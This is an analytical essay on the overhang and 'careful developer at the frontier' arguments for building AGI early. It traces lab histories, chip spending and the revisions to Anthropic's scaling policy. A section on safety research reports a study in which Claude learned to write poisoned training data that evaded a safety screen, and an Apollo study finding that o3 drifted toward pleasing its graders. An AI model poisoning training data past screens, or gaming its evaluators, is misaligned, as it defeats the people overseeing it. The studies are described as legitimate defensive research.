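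In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Opponents of a pause used the overhang argument against it. They said a pause would stop developers from training larger models while chip companies kept improving their chips, so AI would jump forward when the pause ended instead of improving gradually. If chips doubled in value for money every 2.5 years, they would be 16 times better value after a ten-year pause and 256 times better after a twenty-year pause.

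By the same calculation, chips would have improved by only about 15% during the six-month pause the letter proposed, so the argument was much weaker against that pause than against a long one.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that even a long pause would lead to a jump only if the restriction ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and they then caught up quickly with where they would otherwise have been. It is doubtful that they would catch up fully, because developers learn from each training run. A very large run would go better if the team had completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

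History offers little support for expecting a jump in progress after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* draws on several hundred graphs of technological progress and reports only one case in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. The land speed record stalled in 1939, when war diverted industry, and rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and after someone put one in a record-breaking car, speeds rose rapidly for two years.

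This is only modest evidence against an overhang in AI, since governments have rarely stopped a technology and then completely freed it. The one good example, record-breaking cars, also differs importantly from AI. These cars account for practically none of the demand for jet engines, so engine makers didn't need them, whereas AI developers are among the biggest buyers of the chips they use.

### What the argument needs

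OpenAI's case has three main premises.

1. The world's stock of chips grows at much the same rate whether or not AI improves.
2. An early AGI would need so much hardware that people could run only a few copies.
3. The years given up before AGI are worth less for safety than the smoother path they buy.

The second premise is doubtful because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run it on about eight. If an AGI needed only eight H100s, the chips that existed in January 2026 could have run almost 1.9 million copies, slightly more than the table's figure for a five-year delay with rapid growth. Building AGI early would then provide little protection.

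In 2022, Holden Karnofsky calculated on his blog, Cold Takes, that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, estimates that the training hardware for an AGI built like a language model could run millions of copies at once. These estimates depend heavily on the kind of AGI that is built. One that had to think for a long time about every step would need many more chips per copy, and the premise remains untested.

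Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the premise would not help much even if it were true. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, they imagine an AI that takes up a large share of the world's computing power but might still be clever enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand faster AIs. They point out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient. They also doubt that building ever smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to make them safe.

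### Whether success creates the chips

The main objection concerns the first premise. Developers who race towards AGI make AI more useful, useful AI attracts money, and much of that money buys chips. Starting early therefore increases the supply of computing power that the strategy was meant to stay ahead of.

There is strong evidence that progress in AI speeds up the growth of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If spending had stayed level and chip performance per dollar had doubled every 2.5 years, these additions would have grown only about 1.3-fold a year. Faster improvement in chips may explain some of the extra growth, but people were clearly buying far more of them, and they probably wouldn't have done so if AI had made no progress.

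The best reply comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that spending more now uses up easy gains that would otherwise have come later. If laboratories buy every available GPU, they can train bigger models the next year. For the next increase, they must wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, to make more. The increase after that requires new factories, which take even longer. He thought humanity would have been safer if it had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million on a larger number of worse computers, because scaling up further would then have been much harder.

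Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now slows it by r days later, and that a later day is worth v of today's days for safety work. Speeding up is then worthwhile if r × v is greater than 1. For work on AI agents built from language models, Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He put v at about 2 for technical research, because researchers could later study more dangerous systems and would take them more seriously. Those two guesses multiply to 1, so speeding up would bring no net gain or loss. He thought later days were worth considerably more than that for policy, which would favour speeding up. Even so, he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up such agents for the sake of safety.

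But Christiano's reply doesn't cover building more chips. In a footnote he put r well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power, meaning that a day gained there causes further acceleration later. The trade then loses at any positive value of v, and the loss grows as the later days become more valuable. A company that accepts his reasoning has some excuse for making full use of existing chips, but none for paying to expand the supply.

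Events partly fit his account. Growth did slow after the surge of 2023, as expected once buyers had taken the chips that were easiest to get. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, so money may become a tighter limit. But 2.5-fold growth a year is still very fast, and buyers have been paying for new factories and data centres, even though the need to build them was supposed to slow growth.

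### What OpenAI did about chips

A year after OpenAI published the argument, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. He was already in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates government. Fortune (2024) calculated that the sum was 13 times global chip sales in 2023. Sam Lessin, an investor and early Facebook executive, dismissed the plan as "showmanship". Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the money, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

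Lovely argued that the plan contradicted Altman's own reasoning, because making computing power cheaper speeds up AI without necessarily helping anyone understand it. He invited Altman to say whether he had changed his mind about overhangs.

OpenAI then took part in an expansion of computing power that would have seemed implausible in 2023. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, which intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. By the end of that year OpenAI had agreed deals for computing power worth more than a trillion dollars. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year. Anthropic's was growing fourfold, and had reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.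 Computing power has grown conspicuously, as in Alexander's reconstruction, but not slowly.

Scarce computing power had been considered a safeguard in 2023, but by 2025 Altman had a new reason for wanting more chips, which was to serve customers. In August 2025 he said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them, and that he expected billions of people to use ChatGPT every day (Fortune, 2025).

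Chips that are already in use could still create an overhang, because a data centre's owner could switch them from answering customers' questions to running copies of an AGI. OpenAI's defenders could say that no idle stock builds up if developers put each new chip to work as soon as it arrives, and Altman's complaint suggests that OpenAI had nothing to spare. But that argument addresses only the danger of a sudden increase in the size of training runs. The number of potential AGI copies may even be growing faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

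The first premise therefore failed in a way that was easy to foresee from Grace's wording, since spending on hardware did not grow on its own schedule. OpenAI also abandoned the argument in practice when it set out to increase the supply of chips, and demand for its products gave it a new reason to hurry. Changing one's mind is reasonable, but if chips were not going to stay scarce, there was less to gain from building AGI early. OpenAI kept going at least as fast, so its wish to build AGI soon probably never depended on the overhang argument.

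The failure also changes the case against a pause. In 2023 a halt to AI development would have reduced demand for chips, making the overhang smaller than opponents of the letter assumed. By late 2026 companies had already installed tens of millions of H100 equivalents, which would remain during a pause even if new orders collapsed. If developers kept improving their algorithms during it, they could resume with far more usable computing power than after a pause in 2023.

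## The argument that a careful developer should be at the frontier

OpenAI also had an older reason for building AGI, unrelated to how many chips exist. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reasoned roughly that someone was going to build AGI, so it had better be someone careful. Three of the four laboratories began partly because their founders distrusted an earlier one that had used the same argument. The full argument has five premises.

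1. Powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one developer decides.
2. Whoever is at the frontier will shape how it turns out.
3. Safety research, and influence over other developers and governments, require frontier models.
4. We are more careful than the people who would otherwise be there.
5. Our entry adds little to the race.

If all five premises are true, a careful group that stays out leaves the world in more danger. Founders say the least about whether their entry speeds up the race, though the argument depends on the answer. A newcomer that makes other developers hurry may do more harm than its caution prevents.

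### From DeepMind to xAI

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started DeepMind in 2010, when few people were interested in machines with general intelligence. The founders thought their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to reduce the technology's dangers but did not think that doing so required pausing it. "I don't see this as a contradictory position," he told the reporters.

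Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team that would work on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre, according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, as quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*. When the founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they insisted on an independent ethics board and a ban on military uses. Facebook offered them more money but refused the conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. Turning down the higher offer is some evidence that the founders' caution was real, but the review says Hassabis also chose Google because he wanted its computing power and thought Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality.

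On 25 May 2015 Altman sent Musk an email, preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, saying he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, run so that the technology would belong to the world, and promised to support regulation. He didn't explain in the email why Google would do it badly, or consider whether a rival would make Google go faster. Musk replied within two hours that it was "probably worth a conversation", and a month later he agreed to a fuller plan.

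Musk supplied the missing reason for distrusting Google. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he believed Google employed about two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and that its co-founder Larry Page did not care about safety. Page had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Musk testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI essentially came out of that discussion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This fits poorly with the dates, since Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at a party in July 2015, after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan. Musk and Page may have argued about it earlier too, but Musk also had an older grievance, because DeepMind had rejected his attempt to buy it in 2014.

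Mallaby writes that OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall" to people who had hoped for a single team. Hassabis was also angry that Musk had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board and then backed a competitor.

Anthropic grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, thought the partnership with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that he and other researchers tried to get the board to push Altman out, and left after they failed. In 2021 a group of about 15 set up Anthropic. In an interview reported by Business Today (2026), Amodei saw no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". The Decoder reports that he has also spoken of leaders whose motivations "are not sincere". Principle may not have been the only motive. Another article in The Decoder,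 summarising the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, describes a long struggle over control and recognition in which Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that a major reason for the company's existence was the need for safety research on frontier systems, which required an institution that could build large models and also put safety first. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, restates the argument and calls the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it argues, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Like Suleyman, Askell and colleagues deny that building what they fear is a contradiction.

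Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to take control of it. In July 2023, a few months after signing the letter asking for a pause, he launched xAI. The South China Morning Post reported that he had accused OpenAI and Google of ignoring the risks to humanity and now offered a "good AGI" as an alternative. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*, he would have paused advanced AI if he could, but he thought a pause unrealistic, so he decided to "grow an AI in a good way". He planned to do this by making the AI as curious as possible, hoping it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

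Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence partly fits the pattern. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Amodei recorded their doubts about Altman before leaving to start their own companies.

This history is awkward for anyone who uses the argument again. A founder who says the last laboratory can't be trusted implies that its founders misjudged how careful they were, or that they changed once they had money and competitors, and either could happen to the new founder too.

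### First, level or close behind

Developers have meant different things by being at the frontier, and how much each premise matters depends on which they mean.

Altman, in his email, and Hassabis, with his single team, both aimed to build advanced AI first. This version of the argument depends heavily on the claim that whoever leads decides the outcome, because coming second would achieve little. A group that expects to win, and to be safe when it does, has less reason to worry about its effect on the race. This version resembles MIRI's 2017 picture of one careful project with a large lead, and it leaves open the same question of what the winner does next.

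A more modest aim is to stay level with the leaders so that competitors and governments have to listen. Askell and colleagues call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more say over policy and industry norms. Amodei has argued that if most of the industry does the right thing, the rest will have little choice but to follow. Musk also wanted influence, and Fortune (2023) reports that he started xAI partly to avoid being sidelined in the race. But a developer gets this influence by competing well, which pushes its rivals to move faster.

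The mildest version of the argument is that a careful developer should follow the frontier closely without advancing it. *Core views* leaned this way in 2023. Anthropic generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and it waited to deploy Claude until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company described a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety must not hasten dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

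A developer will find it hard to stay slightly behind the frontier. It doesn't know what its competitors will release next year, so it may end up far behind or in front, and being in front is much better for business. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, treats a shortage of computing power, a botched training run or a missed change in methods as threats to the company's safety work. Staff who see things that way have a safety reason to build the best model they can. By 2026 the constitution referred to not ceding ground, which sounds more like staying level with competitors than following them.

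### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

Altman asked whether anyone could stop AI, which is much harder than slowing it down. Even if nobody can prevent AGI forever, delaying it from 2030 to 2050 would matter a great deal, because people could use those twenty years to learn how to control it. The frontier argument therefore depends on a stronger claim than Altman made, namely that holding back, and persuading others to hold back, would not gain enough time to be worth it.

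Katja Grace disputed this in her 2022 essay on slowing AI. She argued that most technologies people could build never get built, and that people regularly hold back even valuable ones over safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Valuable technologies also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

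She also saw a double standard among people who worry about AI. They would try to build a godlike, perfectly good machine, but thought it hopeless to persuade researchers, companies or governments to wait. They tended to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. They pictured a slowdown as either sabotage or a perfect world treaty, though it could also mean moving money to safer research, or getting laboratories to agree in advance when they would pause.

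Grace's examples show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for AI. Penicillin was neglected because few people saw its value, and human cloning has never had hundreds of millions of customers, as AI has. Nuclear energy is a closer comparison because it is valuable to companies and states, yet it has grown much more slowly than it could have. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular way of slowing AI was a good idea, but she wanted people to examine the possibility before dismissing it. Altman dismissed it in one sentence of his email.

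The claim that AI is coming anyway was also much more doubtful in 2015 than it is now. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Musk testified at the 2026 trial that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. If that is right, very few people's decisions mattered then. The laboratories that followed helped make it true that AI was coming anyway. Anthropic says that members of its founding team worked out the scaling laws and led the effort to train GPT-3. People who have done that much to bring about powerful AI can't treat its arrival as something beyond their influence.

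Defenders usually point to competition from China. Scott Alexander, in a summary of the case against slowing down that Grace reproduced, wrote that an effort by the AI safety community would mostly slow the United States, and that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless would get there first. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book was unconvinced, because countries more hostile to each other than today's US and China have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation. The reviewer also thought that Altman and Musk had set off the race for reasons unrelated to China. The May 2015 email supports this, since Google is the only competitor mentioned in it. Musk said in 2023 that Chinese leaders had seemed receptive when he warned them that a superintelligence could displace the Communist Party. Congressman Mike Gallagher replied that the warning would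 not be enough to slow China's AI efforts.

In September 2026 the developers themselves weakened the claim that powerful AI is coming at a fixed speed regardless of what they do, which cannot be true if they can choose the pace. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours of the day's first announcement.

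Careful developers at the frontier have yet to show that they can slow AI down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) quotes the familiar reply to calls for a slowdown, that "you cannot stop these models from getting better", because of business pressure and because China might go ahead. That claim is untested because nobody with the power to slow AI has made a sustained attempt to do so.

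Anthropic's constitution makes the argument more carefully than Altman did, because it says only what follows *if* powerful AI is coming regardless. Askell and colleagues add that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that many reasonable people disagree with the company's strategy. This describes the bet honestly, but the company still relies on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, which its own success helps to bring about.

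### What a lead is worth

Being at the frontier matters most if the first developer to reach a given point gains a lasting advantage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander doubted that AI would work this way. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but nobody gained a lasting advantage from developing it first, and every developed country now has it. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas a country without stealth bombers just has slightly worse planes. Alexander expected a developer two years behind to have slightly worse AI.

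He made an exception for a hard takeoff, because there would be a threshold to reach first and a developer could lose the race to it. But he also thought developers would have almost no hope of keeping control in a hard takeoff, since the AI would advance far beyond its current level before they could correct it. So people who want to win the race because a hard takeoff is possible should worry more about alignment than about who is ahead. Coming second is acceptable for people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology.

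This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to get there first, though Alexander allowed one exception. He would want a group to win if it had learned how to align AI and couldn't get everyone else to adopt its method. He added that nobody yet knew how to do this, and developers' methods are still imperfect. Without a working method, a careful developer has little to gain from winning except the chance to stop.

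His argument is weaker against the aim of staying level. A company can influence laws and industry habits without first crossing any threshold, and the laws that governments pass while AI is improving gradually may still be in force later. Staying level also requires a smaller lead than winning does. But this defence gives up the urgency that makes the frontier argument so persuasive, because if nothing decisive happens when one developer pulls ahead, there is less reason to hurry to be among the leaders.

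### Whether safety research needs the biggest models

*Core views* gives several reasons for studying large models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AIs argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers also need to know how a method's performance changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need convincing evidence of the danger, and Anthropic expected to get it only from large models. Paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to look inside the model and change its training.

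These are good reasons for some safety research, but the same document describes other work that doesn't require being at the frontier. Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. Its early successes in working out how a language model computes its answers came from studying small models. Since 2023, open weights have also made it possible for researchers to look inside and retrain models only some months behind the best closed ones, without having to build them. They still can't study the strongest models that way, or observe how a leading developer trains one.

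Anthropic also wanted enough practical knowledge to put the latest safety research into real products quickly. This reason holds even with open weights, because a university can't do that, however good its models are. But careful people could do this work at an existing frontier developer without founding another one. Anthropic's founders would answer that they had tried that at OpenAI.

### Who counts as careful

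Metz and colleagues observed that the people most worried about AI are among the most determined to build it, each convinced that "they alone" can keep it from endangering the world. Anthropic rejects this description. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar criticism, the company told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted transparency rules for every developer, including his own. The reply is fair, because the argument requires a developer only to be more careful than the alternative, not to be the only careful one.

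But even the weaker claim is hard for founders to establish about themselves. A reckless founder would make it as confidently as a careful one, and both would have friends who agreed. Founders also judge themselves by their intentions and their rivals by their behaviour, as Musk's 2026 testimony illustrates. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said AGI's builders must be free from the need to make money, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever somebody else was in charge. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), the judge remarked that a number of people would not want to put "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands" either.

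Even a founder who really is more careful than the people who would otherwise be at the frontier may be making the wrong comparison. A new laboratory usually joins the careless developer there rather than replacing it. DeepMind did not close when Musk and Altman started OpenAI, and OpenAI kept going after Amodei left. A newcomer does some good by taking customers and researchers from its rival, but if it takes the most cautious researchers, the rival may become less careful. About 15 people who wanted tighter controls left OpenAI to build Anthropic. They had failed to change OpenAI from within, so the loss may have been small, but founders who make this argument should still count it.

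### Adding one more laboratory

The best defence of joining is that the other developers would hardly have slowed down if Anthropic's founders had stayed out. By 2021 OpenAI had a billion dollars from Microsoft, GPT-3 was public, and Google had far more computers than OpenAI. By staying out, the founders would have given up any influence over frontier development and delayed it by perhaps a few months.

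A small example shows when that reasoning works. Suppose that a careful newcomer's research and influence lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, but that each month it brings powerful AI forward raises the chance by 0.2 points. If the founders expect to speed things up by two months, joining lowers the risk by a net 0.6 points. But if their success provokes a less careful rival that brings AI forward by another four months, the six months together add 1.2 points, and joining raises the risk by a net 0.2 points.

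The history of AI laboratories suggests that the risk of provoking new rivals is real. DeepMind's sale to Google helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, OpenAI's conduct led to the founding of Anthropic, and ChatGPT drew in nearly everyone else. A founder who assumes that the other developers are already committed overlooks those that don't exist yet. Small effects also add up. If four laboratories each bring AI forward by three months, and each considers that negligible, together they have brought it forward by a year.

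The premise that a new entrant would add little to the race proved wrong for OpenAI. In 2015 Altman was proposing a well-funded competitor in a field that Google dominated, and seven years later that competitor frightened Google into moving faster. The premise was far more plausible for xAI in 2023, when several companies were already racing. But the crowded field also gave Musk's company less chance of changing how the race turned out, which weakened the case for joining.

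## What Anthropic's place at the frontier has achieved and cost

Anthropic is the fullest test of the frontier argument. Its founders gave it as their reason for starting the company in 2021, and by late 2026 they were at the frontier. They have had time to influence other developers, do research that needs large models, and show how careful they are when caution means giving something up.

### The first responsible scaling policy

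In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that require stronger safeguards, or a halt, as models become more capable. Anthropic (2023) modelled its safety levels on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. It placed the models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

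Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock away its parameters and consider deleting them.

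Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to have better safeguards instead of cutting corners to keep up. It hoped rivals would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and governments would then turn the common practice into law. Anthropic (2026) reported in a review of the policy that much of this had happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and some companies added filters against requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish frameworks of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar policies.

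It is much harder to show that Anthropic caused this. Holden Karnofsky, whose essay on sequence thinking warned against relying on one chain of reasoning, worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, an independent evaluator then called ARC Evals. In its first policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and cited proposals from Britain, the EU and the United States. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it welcomed the British government's support for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. Because an outside group was promoting the idea and governments were asking for it, other developers would probably have adopted something similar without Anthropic.

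Going first still mattered because a company that adopts a rule shows its competitors that they can follow it and stay in business, which a non-profit can't show by proposing one. Anthropic could do this only because it had models worth restraining. It probably brought the frameworks forward by some months and made them more detailed. Its effect on the laws is more doubtful. Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it, but Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, suspects that the bill would have passed either way.

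There is better evidence that the policy changed Anthropic itself. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the policy with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy created pressure to do so. Staff in many departments then had to install them, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025.

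Karnofsky was assessing his own project, but he also described what went badly. He wasn't sure that the classifiers were worth the effort, and he worried that the policy had shifted attention from ordinary security to preventing model theft.

### Research that used frontier models

Anthropic's founders argued that safety research needs frontier models, and some of its recent work depends on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, trying to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

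If this works more widely, developers could do far more safety research without hiring more people. But each failure in the study came with a measurement, so the agents always knew whether they were making progress. *TASTE*, a study by Baig, Joren and Benton from the same month, tested whether models could choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Models can evidently improve a known score, but they are still poor judges of which research is worth doing.

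In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. A developer that relies on screening its training data would want to learn this before an attacker does.

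Both studies needed a strong model as the researcher or the attacker, while the models under study were small. An outside group with paid access to Claude could probably have done much of the first study. The second would be harder for a customer, since a company has good reason to stop its customers from practising attacks. Even so, it needed only the permission of some frontier developer. In July 2026 Apollo Research, an independent group, worked with OpenAI on versions of its model o3 from different stages of one training run. They found that later versions were more inclined to please whoever was grading them. The study needed access to unreleased models, which Apollo got through the partnership.

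The premise that safety research needs frontier models has therefore been true for some important work. That is a reason to have careful researchers inside or alongside every frontier developer, but a much weaker reason to found another developer.

### From following the frontier to leading it

Anthropic's founders first described a company that would stay close to the frontier without advancing it. The writer Gwern recalls discussing this with Dario Amodei in October 2022, and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best, so that it never forced rivals to respond. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came to believe that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Ruben Bloom, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the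 frontier".

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and presented it as an advance on the best models available. Some employees have since said that holding back was never an explicit commitment, only the strategy at the time. Publicly, the company had said only that it did not want to speed up progress. The stronger assurances came in private conversations, so outsiders can't determine exactly what Amodei promised. But several people independently formed the impression that Anthropic would hold back, and some of them were deciding whether to invest in the company or support it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic must have known what people believed and did nothing to correct them. That criticism is fair even if nobody at the company intended to mislead.

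By late 2026 Anthropic was no longer following its competitors. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it compares. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, according to Benjamin Todd, who tracks AI forecasts. Raising money to grow also brought pressures. When Anthropic sought investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei acknowledged that people would accuse the company of hypocrisy, and that the hope of future funding could give such investors "soft power".

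Anthropic's models now appear to be speeding up AI research, according to the company's own figures. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Code volume is a poor measure of progress. A more direct measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Claude models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is very large.

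In 2021 it was reasonable to think that one more laboratory would add little to the AI race. That premise no longer holds, because Anthropic has the top-ranked model and its own AI is accelerating its research. But nobody can say how much slower its rivals would have been without it.

### When Anthropic must delay a dangerous model

The promise to pause was the most important part of the 2023 policy. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

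Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it could not use other companies' dangerous models to justify its own, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. It made one exception, for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, again in a footnote. It might lower its own safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The main text stayed as firm as before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

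Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general promise with two narrow ones. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic delay? | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | The same | When it has a clear lead, or when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards |
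| Can rivals' models justify going ahead? | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, if a rival reaches the same danger without equivalent safeguards | Yes, with approval from the board and a separate trust |
| What if rivals are close and careless? | Delay | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |

The first of the new promises applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

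Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless. The frontier argument starts from such a race, which is also the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic has three serious rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of being safe and able to prove it. All three would manage it only about a third of the time. Anthropic led the rankings in November 2026, but that doesn't trigger the first promise either, because OpenAI and Google are too close behind.

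### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the risk to society depends on all developers together. It argued that if one pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company now also used the frontier argument to justify continuing when it might otherwise have stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

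The company also gave more specific reasons. It had found that it could not determine from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. When it activated the level 3 safeguards, it could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work because of such inconclusive evidence would find it hard to persuade others to stop. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

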